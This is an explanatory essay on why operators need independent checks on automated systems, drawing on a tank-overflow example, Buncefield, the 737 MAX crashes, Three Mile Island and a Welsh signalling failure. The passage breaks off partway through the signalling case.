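# When operators cannot check an automated system: lessons from fatal accidents for monitoring, redundancy and independent verification

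## What it means to be unable to check an automated system

Automated systems fly aircraft, signal trains, deliver radiotherapy and fill fuel tanks, usually supervised by a person who can step in. The supervisor seldom sees the process directly and relies on lights, readings and messages, most of which the automated system produces. If the system fails while these indicators stay normal, the supervisor may have no other way to find out. When the failure is sudden and the damage permanent, the first true sign of trouble can be the accident. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, largely by studying accidents.

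In a hypothetical example, a pipeline is filling a 1,000-cubic-metre storage tank with petrol at 100 cubic metres an hour. A float gauge measures the level, and a screen in the control room displays it. The float jams when the tank is 70% full. Petrol keeps flowing in and the tank will overflow in three hours, but the screen still shows 70%.

A *report* is anything an automated system conveys to the person supervising it, about itself or about the process, such as the 70% on the screen, a light or the absence of an alarm. The *operator* is the person supervising the system, here a control-room worker, elsewhere a pilot, a signaller, a radiotherapist or a driver. If an alarm set to sound at 90% takes its level from the same float, it will stay silent, and its silence will be a second false report with the same cause. If nothing else guards against an overflow, the float is a *single point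 of failure*, a component whose failure alone defeats the protection.

To find out, the operator needs an *independent check*, meaning a way to test the report that would not be affected by whatever might have made the report wrong. She could lower a measuring tape through a hatch in the roof. She could also read a meter on the pipeline. Two hours at 100 cubic metres an hour is 200 cubic metres, enough to take the tank from 70% to 90%. A second screen fed by the same float would not help. Nor would a thorough knowledge of the gauge, since even an expert cannot tell from the screen whether the float has jammed or the tank has stopped filling. Being unable to check is also a matter of degree. The tape may be at the top of a fifteen-metre ladder, and someone with twenty tanks to watch will not climb it every half hour.

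Designers usually add protection, such as a separate float near the top that shuts the inlet valve at 95% without anyone's help. This is an *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action (letting in more petrol) unless a stated condition holds (a level below 95%). If the float's switch has rusted solid, the protection is gone, but nothing shows this until the level reaches 95%. This is an *undetected dangerous failure*. A *proof test*, such as lifting the float by hand once a year, can reveal such faults. Designers may also fit three gauges and a *voting* rule, for example to close the valve when two of the three read high. Voting still works if one float jams, but the same sludge can jam all three just as easily. That would be a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event or shared weakness disables several supposedly separate channels.

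After ten years of correct readings, the operator may check the gauge less often than its possible failures require. Psychologists call this *automation complacency* and have studied it in experiments. If a tanker driver then phones to say that he smells petrol, and she relies on the screen's reading of 70% instead, she is showing *automation bias*, which means following a system's prompt, or the absence of one, over other available evidence.

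### Three ways to be wrong

A broken gauge is not always dangerous. If the jam trips a fault detector and the screen shows "gauge fault" instead of a number, the operator knows she has lost the measurement. She can then close the valve or send someone up with the tape.

The rusted switch at 95% is wrong, but it gives no light or sound, exactly as on every ordinary day, so the operator cannot tell whether it has nothing to signal or has lost the ability to signal. Designers can partly remedy this by making the device send a regular pulse while it is working, so that the loss of the pulse signals a fault.

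The frozen gauge is worse because its reading is wrong but looks normal. An operator who feels uneasy about the delivery will check the screen and see nothing amiss. They then have to weigh any clue to the contrary, such as a delivery that has run on too long, against that reading. The healthy pulse doesn't reveal the fault, since a gauge with sound electronics and a jammed float keeps sending it. Whether silence is also falsely reassuring depends partly on habit. Operators who have learned to wait for alarms take silence to mean that all is well, so a dead alarm can mislead them as much as a false reading.

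### Wrong, strong, and silent

So far the gauge only displays the level, but many systems also act on their own readings. If a controller keeps the tank's inlet valve open until the gauge reads 80%, it will hold the valve open indefinitely once the gauge jams at 70%. That would be correct if the tank were at 70%, but it is at 98%.

The safety researchers Dekker and Woods (2024) named this combination in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. The system is *wrong* because its actions fit its model of the world but not the situation it is actually in, and it cannot detect the difference. It is *strong* because somebody has given it the authority to act, even against the people on the spot. It is *silent* because those people cannot readily see what it is doing, what it will do next or why. Silence in this sense includes not only a missing alarm but also a controller behind a screen full of normal readings.

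The main case is a pair of crashes that killed 346 people, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and gave false readings on both flights. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, stopped for five, and repeated this for as long as the false reading lasted. Before the first crash, neither the manuals nor the training had mentioned MCAS by name, so the Lion Air crew were trying to counter a function they did not know existed.

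Dekker and Woods reject the claim, which many people made after the crashes, that "the automation" had not failed because the software did what its specification required. They argue that the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of taking over all belong to the system, and that this system failed badly. They also reject the view that the crashes came down to a basic design error with a standard remedy, a second sensor. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A second sensor, properly compared with the first, would have dealt with this false input, but a system can misjudge its situation for many other reasons, including software errors, and nobody can list them all in advance. The three words are useful in practice because a designer who cannot rule out "wrong" can still reduce "strong" and "silent".

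### Whether a person can step in in time

Making the system less silent helps only if the operator then has time to do something. The condition for a human rescue is an inequality:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

*Time to harm* is the interval between the failure and the point after which nothing can prevent the injury. It starts when the float jams, whether or not anyone notices.

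Car makers use a similar inequality. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard began. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore often an estimate, and it is prudent to use the low end of that estimate.

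Nuclear power has useful definitions for the left-hand side. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in draft in 2006, deals with work that reactor staff do by hand after a fire. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching equipment, travelling to the spot, doing the job and confirming that it worked, all of which are easy to leave out of an estimate made at a desk. Both must fit into the "available time", which the NRC measures from the cue for action. A silent failure gives no cue to measure from, so time to detect needs a separate term.

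The same guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. An average operator's times are therefore the wrong ones to use in the inequality.

Here are three invented cases, with the beam and the car given the benefit of an alarm that works at once.

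| Failure | Detect | Diagnose | Act | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy beam far too strong | 0.3 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 0.05 s |
| Car steering towards a barrier | 1.5 s | 2 s | 1 s | 4.5 s | 4 s |
| Frozen tank gauge, tape reading every 4 hours | about 4 h | 10 min | 5 min | about 4¼ h | 3 h |

No operator, however skilled or attentive, could stop the beam in time, because a person takes several times as long to react as the beam takes to cause harm. Only an automatic device can do that, so anything the operator does to prevent harm has to come before anyone switches the beam on.

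The driver is half a second too late. A rule such as "brake first, work out why later" would save him by removing most of the two seconds he spends on diagnosis, provided that braking is safe. If the alarm came slightly later, he would be too late even with the rule.

The operator has three hours to prevent harm, and she fails because she has no tape reading. A check just after the jam would not help, because the true level is still close to 70%. If the tape is accurate to 2% of the tank's capacity, the discrepancy takes 12 minutes to show. In the worst case, someone checks just before those 12 minutes are up, misses the discrepancy, and does not check again for a full interval, T. With 15 minutes for diagnosis and action, T + 12 + 15 must be less than 180, so T must be under 153 minutes. A reading every two hours is enough. If the pipeline company raises the flow to 150 cubic metres an hour,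 the time to harm falls to 120 minutes and the discrepancy shows after 8, so T must be under 97 minutes. Readings every two hours are then too infrequent, even though nothing in the control room has changed.

Something very similar happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, where a tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. Official accident investigations reconstruct what happened and why, chiefly to prevent a repetition. *Identification of instrumented level detection and measurement systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives that as the purpose of the board that investigated Buncefield. The findings of such investigations are often the fullest public account of how a system failed, though they cover only systems that failed.

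*Buncefield*, an account by the Competent Authority, the two regulators responsible for the site, reports that the level display froze at 03:05 while petrol continued to flow into Tank 912. The staff usually relied on alarms, but all three of the gauge's alarms depended on the frozen reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch, which should have closed the valves, was not working. By 05:37 the tank was overflowing, and the explosion came just after 06:01.

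Two and a half hours passed between the gauge freezing and the tank overflowing. The supervisors could probably have stopped the flow in a fraction of that time, though it would have been awkward. The red "stop" button on the screen had never been connected to anything, which some of them did not know, so they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site. But they had no reason to try. They had no separate display of the flow in the pipeline, and although they could in theory have calculated it from how fast the tank was filling, they needed a working gauge to do so. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose without their knowledge from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, which cut the time needed to fill any given space by almost two-fifths.

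The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this predicament 45 years earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared it to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he gets no sense of where his limbs are. Similarly, the power to stop a machine is not enough if the operator doesn't know that it needs stopping. Wiener thought this applied to slow processes too. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, he suggested, might be bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier.

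### Safe states and irreversible harm

The tank operator has a great advantage because she can close the valve. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can do no harm, such as beam off, train stopped or inlet shut. When an operator can reach one easily, suspicion is enough reason to use it. The tank operator doesn't need to know whether the float, the screen or her own arithmetic is wrong, so the diagnosis term drops almost to zero. If she closes the valve unnecessarily, the delivery is late.

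An aircraft in flight cannot quickly reach such a state. Pilots who distrust a reading must keep flying, so they need to know which reading is false and what the true value is. A check that shows only that two instruments disagree leaves them to work out both. Switching the automation off may not be enough either. Dekker and Woods relate that the procedure recommended after the Lion Air crash had pilots adjust the horizontal tail with a hand wheel. On the Ethiopian flight, the air loads at high speed were too great for the wheel to work. The remaining option was to restore electric power to the tail, which reactivated MCAS.

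A safe state can also stop being safe as conditions change. At Buncefield, closing the valves before 05:37 would have prevented the accident. Half an hour later, a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across lay over the depot and its surroundings. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw it and alerted the staff, and somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. The Competent Authority concluded that a spark from the pump probably lit the cloud.

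When an error can cause irreversible harm, it has to be caught before the harm occurs. If a thermostat reads five degrees high, the office gets cold, people complain, and a technician replaces it. The cold office serves as an independent check, late but still useful. If an error kills someone, the death comes too late as a check to protect that person. Wiener wrote of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", and concluded that people had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into such a machine before starting it. A radiotherapist needs to be just as sure of the beam setting, and has to confirm it with something other than the display, because an error in the setting would make the display wrong too.

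## Deciding which reports need an independent check

Pilots and control-room workers receive hundreds of reports an hour and cannot test them all, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones need an independent check. A workable procedure for deciding has five steps.

1. List every report on which a person or a controller acts. Silences belong on the list, and so do values that one machine sends to another without anybody seeing them.
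2. For each report, suppose that it is wrong and that the recipient acts on it. Write down the worst result, without yet counting on an alert operator to prevent it.
3. Estimate the time to harm, using the low end of the range.
4. Ask what else would reveal the error, who would see it and how soon. Anything that draws on the same source does not count.
5. Subtract the time people would need to detect, diagnose and act from the time to harm. Rank the reports by this margin, smallest first, and put irreversible harm ahead of harm that somebody can repair.

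If the petrol tank's gauge freezes and the operator takes a tape reading every four hours, the margin is 180 − (240 + 12 + 15) = −87 minutes, where 12 is the number of minutes before the discrepancy shows on the tape. Readings every two hours raise the margin to +33 minutes. If the gauge displays "gauge fault" as soon as it jams, the margin is 165 minutes, and the operator doesn't need scheduled tape readings to guard against that fault.

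Likelihood is deliberately left off the list because it often can't be estimated reliably. Maintenance records may show how often floats jam, but nobody has records of how often new software will act on a false reading, and a guess at the rate can push a lethal item to the bottom of the page. Likelihood is safer to use for settling ties. Most of the damage to the analysis happens at step 2, when an analyst writes "the crew will notice and correct it" and so assumes the answer to step 4.

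### Starting from parts or from commands

Engineers have two established methods for doing much of this work. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts list and record how each part can fail, how the failure would affect neighbouring parts and the whole system, how severe the effect would be, and how anyone would detect it. The tank's float would get a row reading "jams; display freezes and valve stays open; overflow; no detection". FMEA is good at exposing single points of failure, but it misses accidents in which no part breaks, such as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose software ran as written. It also tends to miss combinations of failures, because it considers each row separately.

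System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the process and what information the controller gets back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the tank, one unsafe action is "keeps the inlet valve open when the tank is full". The analysts look for everything that could lead to it, such as a jammed float or a working gauge set up for a larger tank. People count as controllers too, so the analysts examine "the operator leaves the valve open" in the same way.

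STPA gives no failure rates and does not prioritize its many scenarios. It also depends on the diagram, since analysts will not examine an information flow that nobody drew. The methods complement each other fairly well. Analysts can use STPA to find the reports that matter and FMEA to find the parts that can falsify them, but the ranking by margin has to come from steps 3 to 5.

### The 737 MAX as Boeing first built it

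MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes, is a good test of the procedure. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash, explains that Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up (the flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the aircraft tends to pitch up or down. Pilots can also pitch the aircraft with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot compensate.

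The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, described two features of MCAS that worsened the effects of a false reading. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so several commands in a row could move it further than the elevator could counter. MCAS also reset whenever a pilot trimmed the nose back up with the electric switch and then let go, and it gave another nose-down command five seconds later. This happened however short the correction was, so tapping the switch for one second gained the pilot little and still led to another nose-down command.

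The aircraft has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that the aircraft also uses the vanes' readings to calculate airspeed and altitude, and that a high reading sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. One bad vane could therefore produce half a dozen symptoms. An alert called AOA DISAGREE should have appeared when the vanes differed, but according to the FAA it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

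Applied to the original design, the procedure gives something like this, with rough times.

| Report | Who or what acts on it | Result if it is wrong | Time to harm | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack sent to MCAS | MCAS | Repeated nose-down commands | A minute or so, once corrections fall short | The other vane, which MCAS ignored |
| Stick shaker | Pilots | They lower the nose near the ground | Under a minute | The other side's shaker, the other displays |
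| Captain's airspeed and altitude | Pilots | They fly at the wrong speed or height | Minutes | The first officer's display, the standby instrument |
| No AOA DISAGREE alert | Pilots and maintenance engineers | A faulty vane stays on the aircraft | Until the next take-off | Nothing that names the vane |
| "Passed" after fitting a new vane | The engineer releasing the aircraft | A faulty vane flies | Until the next take-off | A second test with proper equipment |

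The value sent to MCAS most needs an independent check, because the harm is irreversible, there is little time to respond and no pilot sees the number. The maintenance items have hours of margin, but an extra test on the ground takes little effort. The captain's airspeed already has two independent checks, although it looks alarming.

The certification process still accepted the single sensor. KNKT traced this to incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond and to an incomplete review of the other alerts they would face. A hazard rating depends heavily on such assumptions, because a nose-down push that is minor if the pilot corrects it at once can otherwise kill everyone on board. KNKT separately examined Boeing's assumptions about the crew's first response, how soon they would recognise the fault, and their workload. These assumptions followed industry guidelines, so another manufacturer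 following the same guidelines might have made the same mistake.

According to the flight recorder from the first crash, MCAS started its first ten-second push at 06:22:33 local time, and the crew began to trim against it at 06:22:44, after the push had ended. Their eleven-second response was not slow for people already dealing with a vibrating control column and two disagreement alerts.

Analysts using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would easily find the angle-of-attack vane failure, since a high reading from a single vane brings the nose down. They could miss that the same failure also sets off the stick shaker and airspeed alerts, which slow the crew's response, while the severity rating assumes a quick one. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would start from "MCAS commands nose-down when the angle of attack is normal" and would also have to ask why a pilot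 might not switch off the electric trim. They could have found one reason before any aircraft flew, because the manuals and training left out MCAS.

### The flight that landed

The vane that brought down Lion Air 610 had been on the aircraft for less than a day. KNKT found that on four flights between 26 and 28 October 2018, warning flags had replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased fault messages. The equipment passed each time, but the flags came back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane with a second-hand one (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, and it read 21° too high.

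An installation test should have exposed the error. The manual recommended a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have, but also allowed the engineer to move the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, checking the value on the stall-warning computer each time. The engineer did not record the values. He later gave investigators photographs of the work, but the clock on the captain's display showed a time before the new vane had arrived, and the pictures of the stall-warning computer came from a different aircraft. The FAA notes that KNKT verified that this procedure identifies a miscalibrated vane. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked the repair shop's certificate and the shop disputed the findings.

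Lion Air flight 43 left Denpasar for Jakarta at 22:20, and the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) describes what the crew did. At about 400 feet the captain saw the IAS DISAGREE alert, which meant the two airspeed readings differed. He gave control to the first officer, compared both main displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. He then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and moved the stabiliser trim switches to CUT OUT. The first officer flew the rest of the way with manual trim, and they landed in Jakarta an hour and a half after take-off.

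This captain used an independent check for his airspeed. He had none for the angle of attack but did not need one, because cutting off the electric trim stops a false command whatever its cause. He continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active. None of the three checklists he worked through included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

After landing, the captain told the engineer about the problem and logged the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator's artificial "feel" system. He did not log the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. The Jakarta engineer flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance task for AOA DISAGREE would have led him to the vane. He had no reason to perform that task because the alert had never worked on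 that aircraft.

### Lion Air 610

At 06:20, as the aircraft reached 80 knots on the runway, the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes already differed by 21°, but the two airspeeds, 79 and 81 knots, looked normal. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. According to KNKT's timeline, four seconds after the aircraft left the ground the first officer called out the airspeed disagreement and asked whether the captain intended to return, but the captain did not answer.

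At 06:21, the altitude readings also disagreed, by 230 feet. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and was told 900 feet, while the pilots' displays read 790 and 1,040. The question was sensible, but the answer was less independent than it sounded, because controllers generally see the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond.

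At 06:22, the captain told the first officer to take control, much as the captain of flight 43 had done. The first officer replied "standby" and did not take over. They retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to operate, and it made its first ten-second push. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps again, and MCAS pushed for another eight seconds while the flaps were at their first setting.

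*06:23 and 06:24.* The long pushes stopped once the flaps were further out. For more than two minutes the crew could manage the aircraft, though they had no way of knowing why. The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it.

The flaps came up again, with no discussion of them on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed at 06:25:27. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over the next five minutes or so. After each one, the crew trimmed the nose back up, usually for several seconds, and kept the stabiliser within a workable range. Meanwhile, the first officer read out a checklist for the wrong problem and acknowledged several new headings from controllers, who knew only that the flight had a "flight control problem".

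At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. Six seconds later, the first officer replied that he had control. The timeline contains no briefing about the trim.

At 06:31, MCAS trimmed the nose down for eight seconds and the first officer trimmed it back up for one. In the remaining 45 seconds or so, MCAS trimmed down four more times, for three, eight and four seconds and then until the recording ended, while he trimmed up for nine seconds in all. By then he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms). When he said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to the controller, answered "it's ok". The recorder stopped at 06:31:54, one minute after the first officer took control, and all 189 people on board died.

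The crew had some of the information they needed. They could have used the standby instrument to identify the bad display, and the stabiliser was visibly moving. But a 737's stabiliser also moves by itself on ordinary flights, through the speed trim system, of which MCAS is part. The nose-down movement also stopped each time the captain pressed his trim switch, whereas a permanently runaway motor would have kept running. The crew could not have known that MCAS existed, that extending the flaps would stop it or that their corrections restarted it. The most useful fact, that the cut-out switches had worked on the same aircraft the night before, was missing from the log.

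### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information. On 7 November 2018, as an interim measure, the FAA had ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which the last step was to use the cut-out switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

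The left vane failed soon after take-off. BEA (2023), the French accident investigation bureau, describes it as having broken. For a time before MCAS activated, the crew had a stick shaker and conflicting displays, as both Lion Air crews had, but the stabiliser was still in its proper place. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an aviation safety library, reports that the crew tried and failed to keep the autopilot engaged. MCAS then pushed the nose down four times. The thrust stayed at its take-off setting throughout, and the crew found it increasingly hard, and eventually impossible, to hold the nose up.

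The pilots did cut off the electric trim, but too late for the hand wheel to work. They lacked a check in the first part of the flight, when a message identifying the left vane as faulty would have shown them which instruments to trust and left them free to attend to their speed.

### Nine factors, and the argument about the crews

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, in chronological order and without weighting them. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reprints them in full; in short, they are:

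1. Boeing's design and the certification relied on assumptions about crew response that proved wrong.
2. On that basis, and after an incomplete review of the accompanying alerts, the certification process accepted a single sensor for MCAS.
3. The single sensor left MCAS vulnerable to a false input.
4. The manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS.
5. AOA DISAGREE did not work, so the crew could not log it and the engineers could not use it.
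6. The replacement vane had a calibration error that the repair shop did not notice.
7. Investigators could not establish that anyone had performed the installation test properly.
8. The crew of flight 43 did not log the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure.
9. The crew of flight 610 could not manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls together, and trainers had seen similar weaknesses in them before.

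The training records support the last item. Both men had passed their most recent checks, but an assessor noted in 2013 that the first officer tended to fixate, and another noted in 2014 that he had failed to identify the right checklist. The captain's record contained remarks about teamwork and communication.

Nurcahyo Utomo, a KNKT investigator, said that the crash required all nine factors together and that removing any one would have prevented it (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). That goes further than KNKT's own definition, under which removing a factor would only have made the accident less likely or less severe. The weaker claim is easier to defend. If the alert had worked fully, for example, the engineer in Jakarta might have found the problem with the vane, or he might have erased another message.

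Investigators disagreed publicly about the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian investigators' report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributed it to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that EAIB had paid too little attention to human performance. BEA agreed with EAIB about MCAS but wanted an analysis of the crew's actions before MCAS activated, and its summary page on the accident lists "inappropriate actions by the crew" among the causes. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater part than the design.

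Flight 43 is the best evidence that crew actions mattered, since the same fault on the same aircraft ended in a normal landing. It does not show that Boeing could reasonably rely on those actions, because only one of the three crews that faced a false angle-of-attack reading landed safely. Under the NRC's distinction, Flight 43 shows that recovery was feasible but is very little evidence that it was reliable. A designer doing step 4 cannot choose which pilots will be on duty, and has to allow for the one whose assessor wrote "fixation" in his file.

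The American and French complaint is persuasive for a different reason. Analysts can replace a bad assumption about response times with a better one only if somebody studies what real crews did in those seconds. If an investigation examines only MCAS, analysts will have to guess again in the next hazard assessment.

### Comparing two sensors, then checking each one

Under the redesign the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS uses both angle-of-attack vanes, so a single faulty vane should no longer activate it. It can act only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it has to stop while the pilots can still control the pitch with the column. The AOA DISAGREE alert became standard on every 737 MAX. Crews received revised procedures and more training, and the vane repair manual now includes a final independent check. Airlines also had to test both vanes on each aircraft with a fixture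 before returning it to service.

The FAA also set a requirement relevant to step 2. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. By considering what would happen if the pilots were slow, Boeing and the FAA found another fault, an extremely unlikely one in the flight control computers, that would have required a timely response. It had not caused any crashes. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops erroneous stabiliser commands from the computers.

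When two vanes disagree, there is no majority to show which is wrong, so the pilots still have to work it out. The stick shaker may be going off as they do, and the existing checklist is long. Boeing's newer "enhanced angle-of-attack system" therefore checks each vane against how it should be behaving at that moment. Boeing describes three of the system's five tests. A vane should swing briefly to a high value at take-off, and it should settle near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A vane that jumps to a very high value and loses its anti-icing current has probably hit a bird. If a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the message "AOA FAIL" shows the pilots whether the left or the right vane has failed. A new switch, which Canada's regulator demanded in 2020, lets them silence a false stick shaker.

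The test for a value near zero looks well suited to the Lion Air fault. Fifteen seconds after MCAS first activated on flight 610, the left vane read 18° and the right one −3°. Boeing also says that its engineers searched several million flight records, identified every vane failure in them, and found that the monitors would have caught each one. This is the manufacturer's own account, and it covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened. It also gives no figure for false alarms. Pilots will act on an "AOA FAIL" message, and a false one would make them distrust a good vane.

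The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model to carry the system, on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), which summarises the agency's announcement. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two legal deadlines that run from that approval. After one year, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any 737 MAX unless it has both the enhanced system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. After three years, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without them. AVweb gives the deadlines as October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already flying.

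The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a notice to operators of US-registered aircraft, adds that Boeing must pay for the changes. The FAA has yet to evaluate the equivalent changes for the other 737 MAX models. Until an airline installs the changes, a crew whose vanes disagree will have an alert that does not identify the faulty vane, the long checklist, and the 2020 protections against MCAS.

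## Tracing where a report gets its information

Step 4 of the ranking procedure is to identify what else would reveal an error, excluding anything that draws on the same source. Shared sources are hard to recognize from a control room, where two readings with a common source may appear on different screens, carry different labels or come from different people. The most reliable way to check is to diagram the path from each reading back to its source.

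Start with the report and work backwards. At each link, note what goes in, what comes out, and what would come out if the link stopped working. Continue as far as the physical thing that the report describes. Then draw the proposed check on the same sheet of paper and mark every link that appears in both chains. For the petrol tank, the chains look like this:

- Screen ← control-room computer ← cable ← float ← surface of the petrol
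- Operator's eye ← wet mark on the tape ← surface of the petrol

The float and the tape have only the petrol in common, so the tape is a good check on the float. But the screen shows a percentage and the tape gives a depth in metres. If the operator converts metres to a percentage with the same table that the computer uses, and that table is for a larger tank, the tape and the screen will agree on a wrong answer. The table therefore belongs on the drawing that traces the readings, as does anything else that could make both readings wrong, such as a common power supply or a technician who serviced both instruments on the same morning. Even with a shared table, the tape will expose a jammed float, but something else has to test the table.

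People tracing a report can easily forget to ask what it shows when a link fails. If the cable breaks, the screen might go blank, or it might keep showing the last value the computer received, which nobody will question.

### Three Mile Island: a light that stopped at the command

On 28 March 1979, feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling water, stopped flowing at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The cooling water heated up and expanded, and its pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal. A relief valve opened, as designed, at the top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that regulates the pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Part of the reactor's core melted, but nobody died in the accident.

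The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the control room's indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The light's information can be traced back to an electrical signal and then to the control system, but not to the valve. A position switch on the valve would have made the light show the valve's actual position, the information the operators needed.

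Other instruments did respond to the leak. A thermometer on the pipe that carried the escaping water showed a high temperature, and its reading did not depend on the valve's control signal. But a valve on that pipe had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there. They also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and closed. The reading therefore did little to help them distinguish a stuck valve from usual conditions. The tank that collected the leaking water had its own gauges, on a panel behind the main console.

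The most misleading instrument was the pressuriser level gauge, which was working correctly. It showed the water level rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser, even as the total amount of water fell. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel directly, and the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling water, which was the wrong thing to do in a leak, and more than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve in the leaking pipe. The gauge's chain ended at the water in the pressuriser, but the operators wanted to know about the water around the core. Anyone tracing a report should write down what the operator will use it for, and check that the chain ends at what the operator needs to know for that use.

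The state of the control room made the problem harder to diagnose. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, inspectors found many instruments out of calibration, and a maintenance tag had hidden one of the lights for the emergency feedwater valves. The commission also blamed deficient training and improper decisions by the operating staff for turning a minor incident into a serious accident. Better training might well have helped the operators find the leak from other readings, but the relief valve light still would not have shown whether the valve was open.

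### Cambrian Coast: one fault in the upload and the check

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without speed restrictions that the signallers believed were in force. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the signalling data in unusual detail.

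The line has no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. These appear on a screen in the driver's cab, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at the terminal of a separate system, GEST. Seven restrictions were in force that autumn, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

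The data took these two paths:

- Upload: signaller → GEST terminal → **GEST server** → radio block centre → train
- Display: radio block centre → **GEST server** → GEST terminal → signaller

When data came back from the radio block centre, the server compared it with what the signallers had entered. The terminal showed green flags for matches and red flags for mismatches. One part of the server's program, the "Operation thread", handled both the upload and the comparison.

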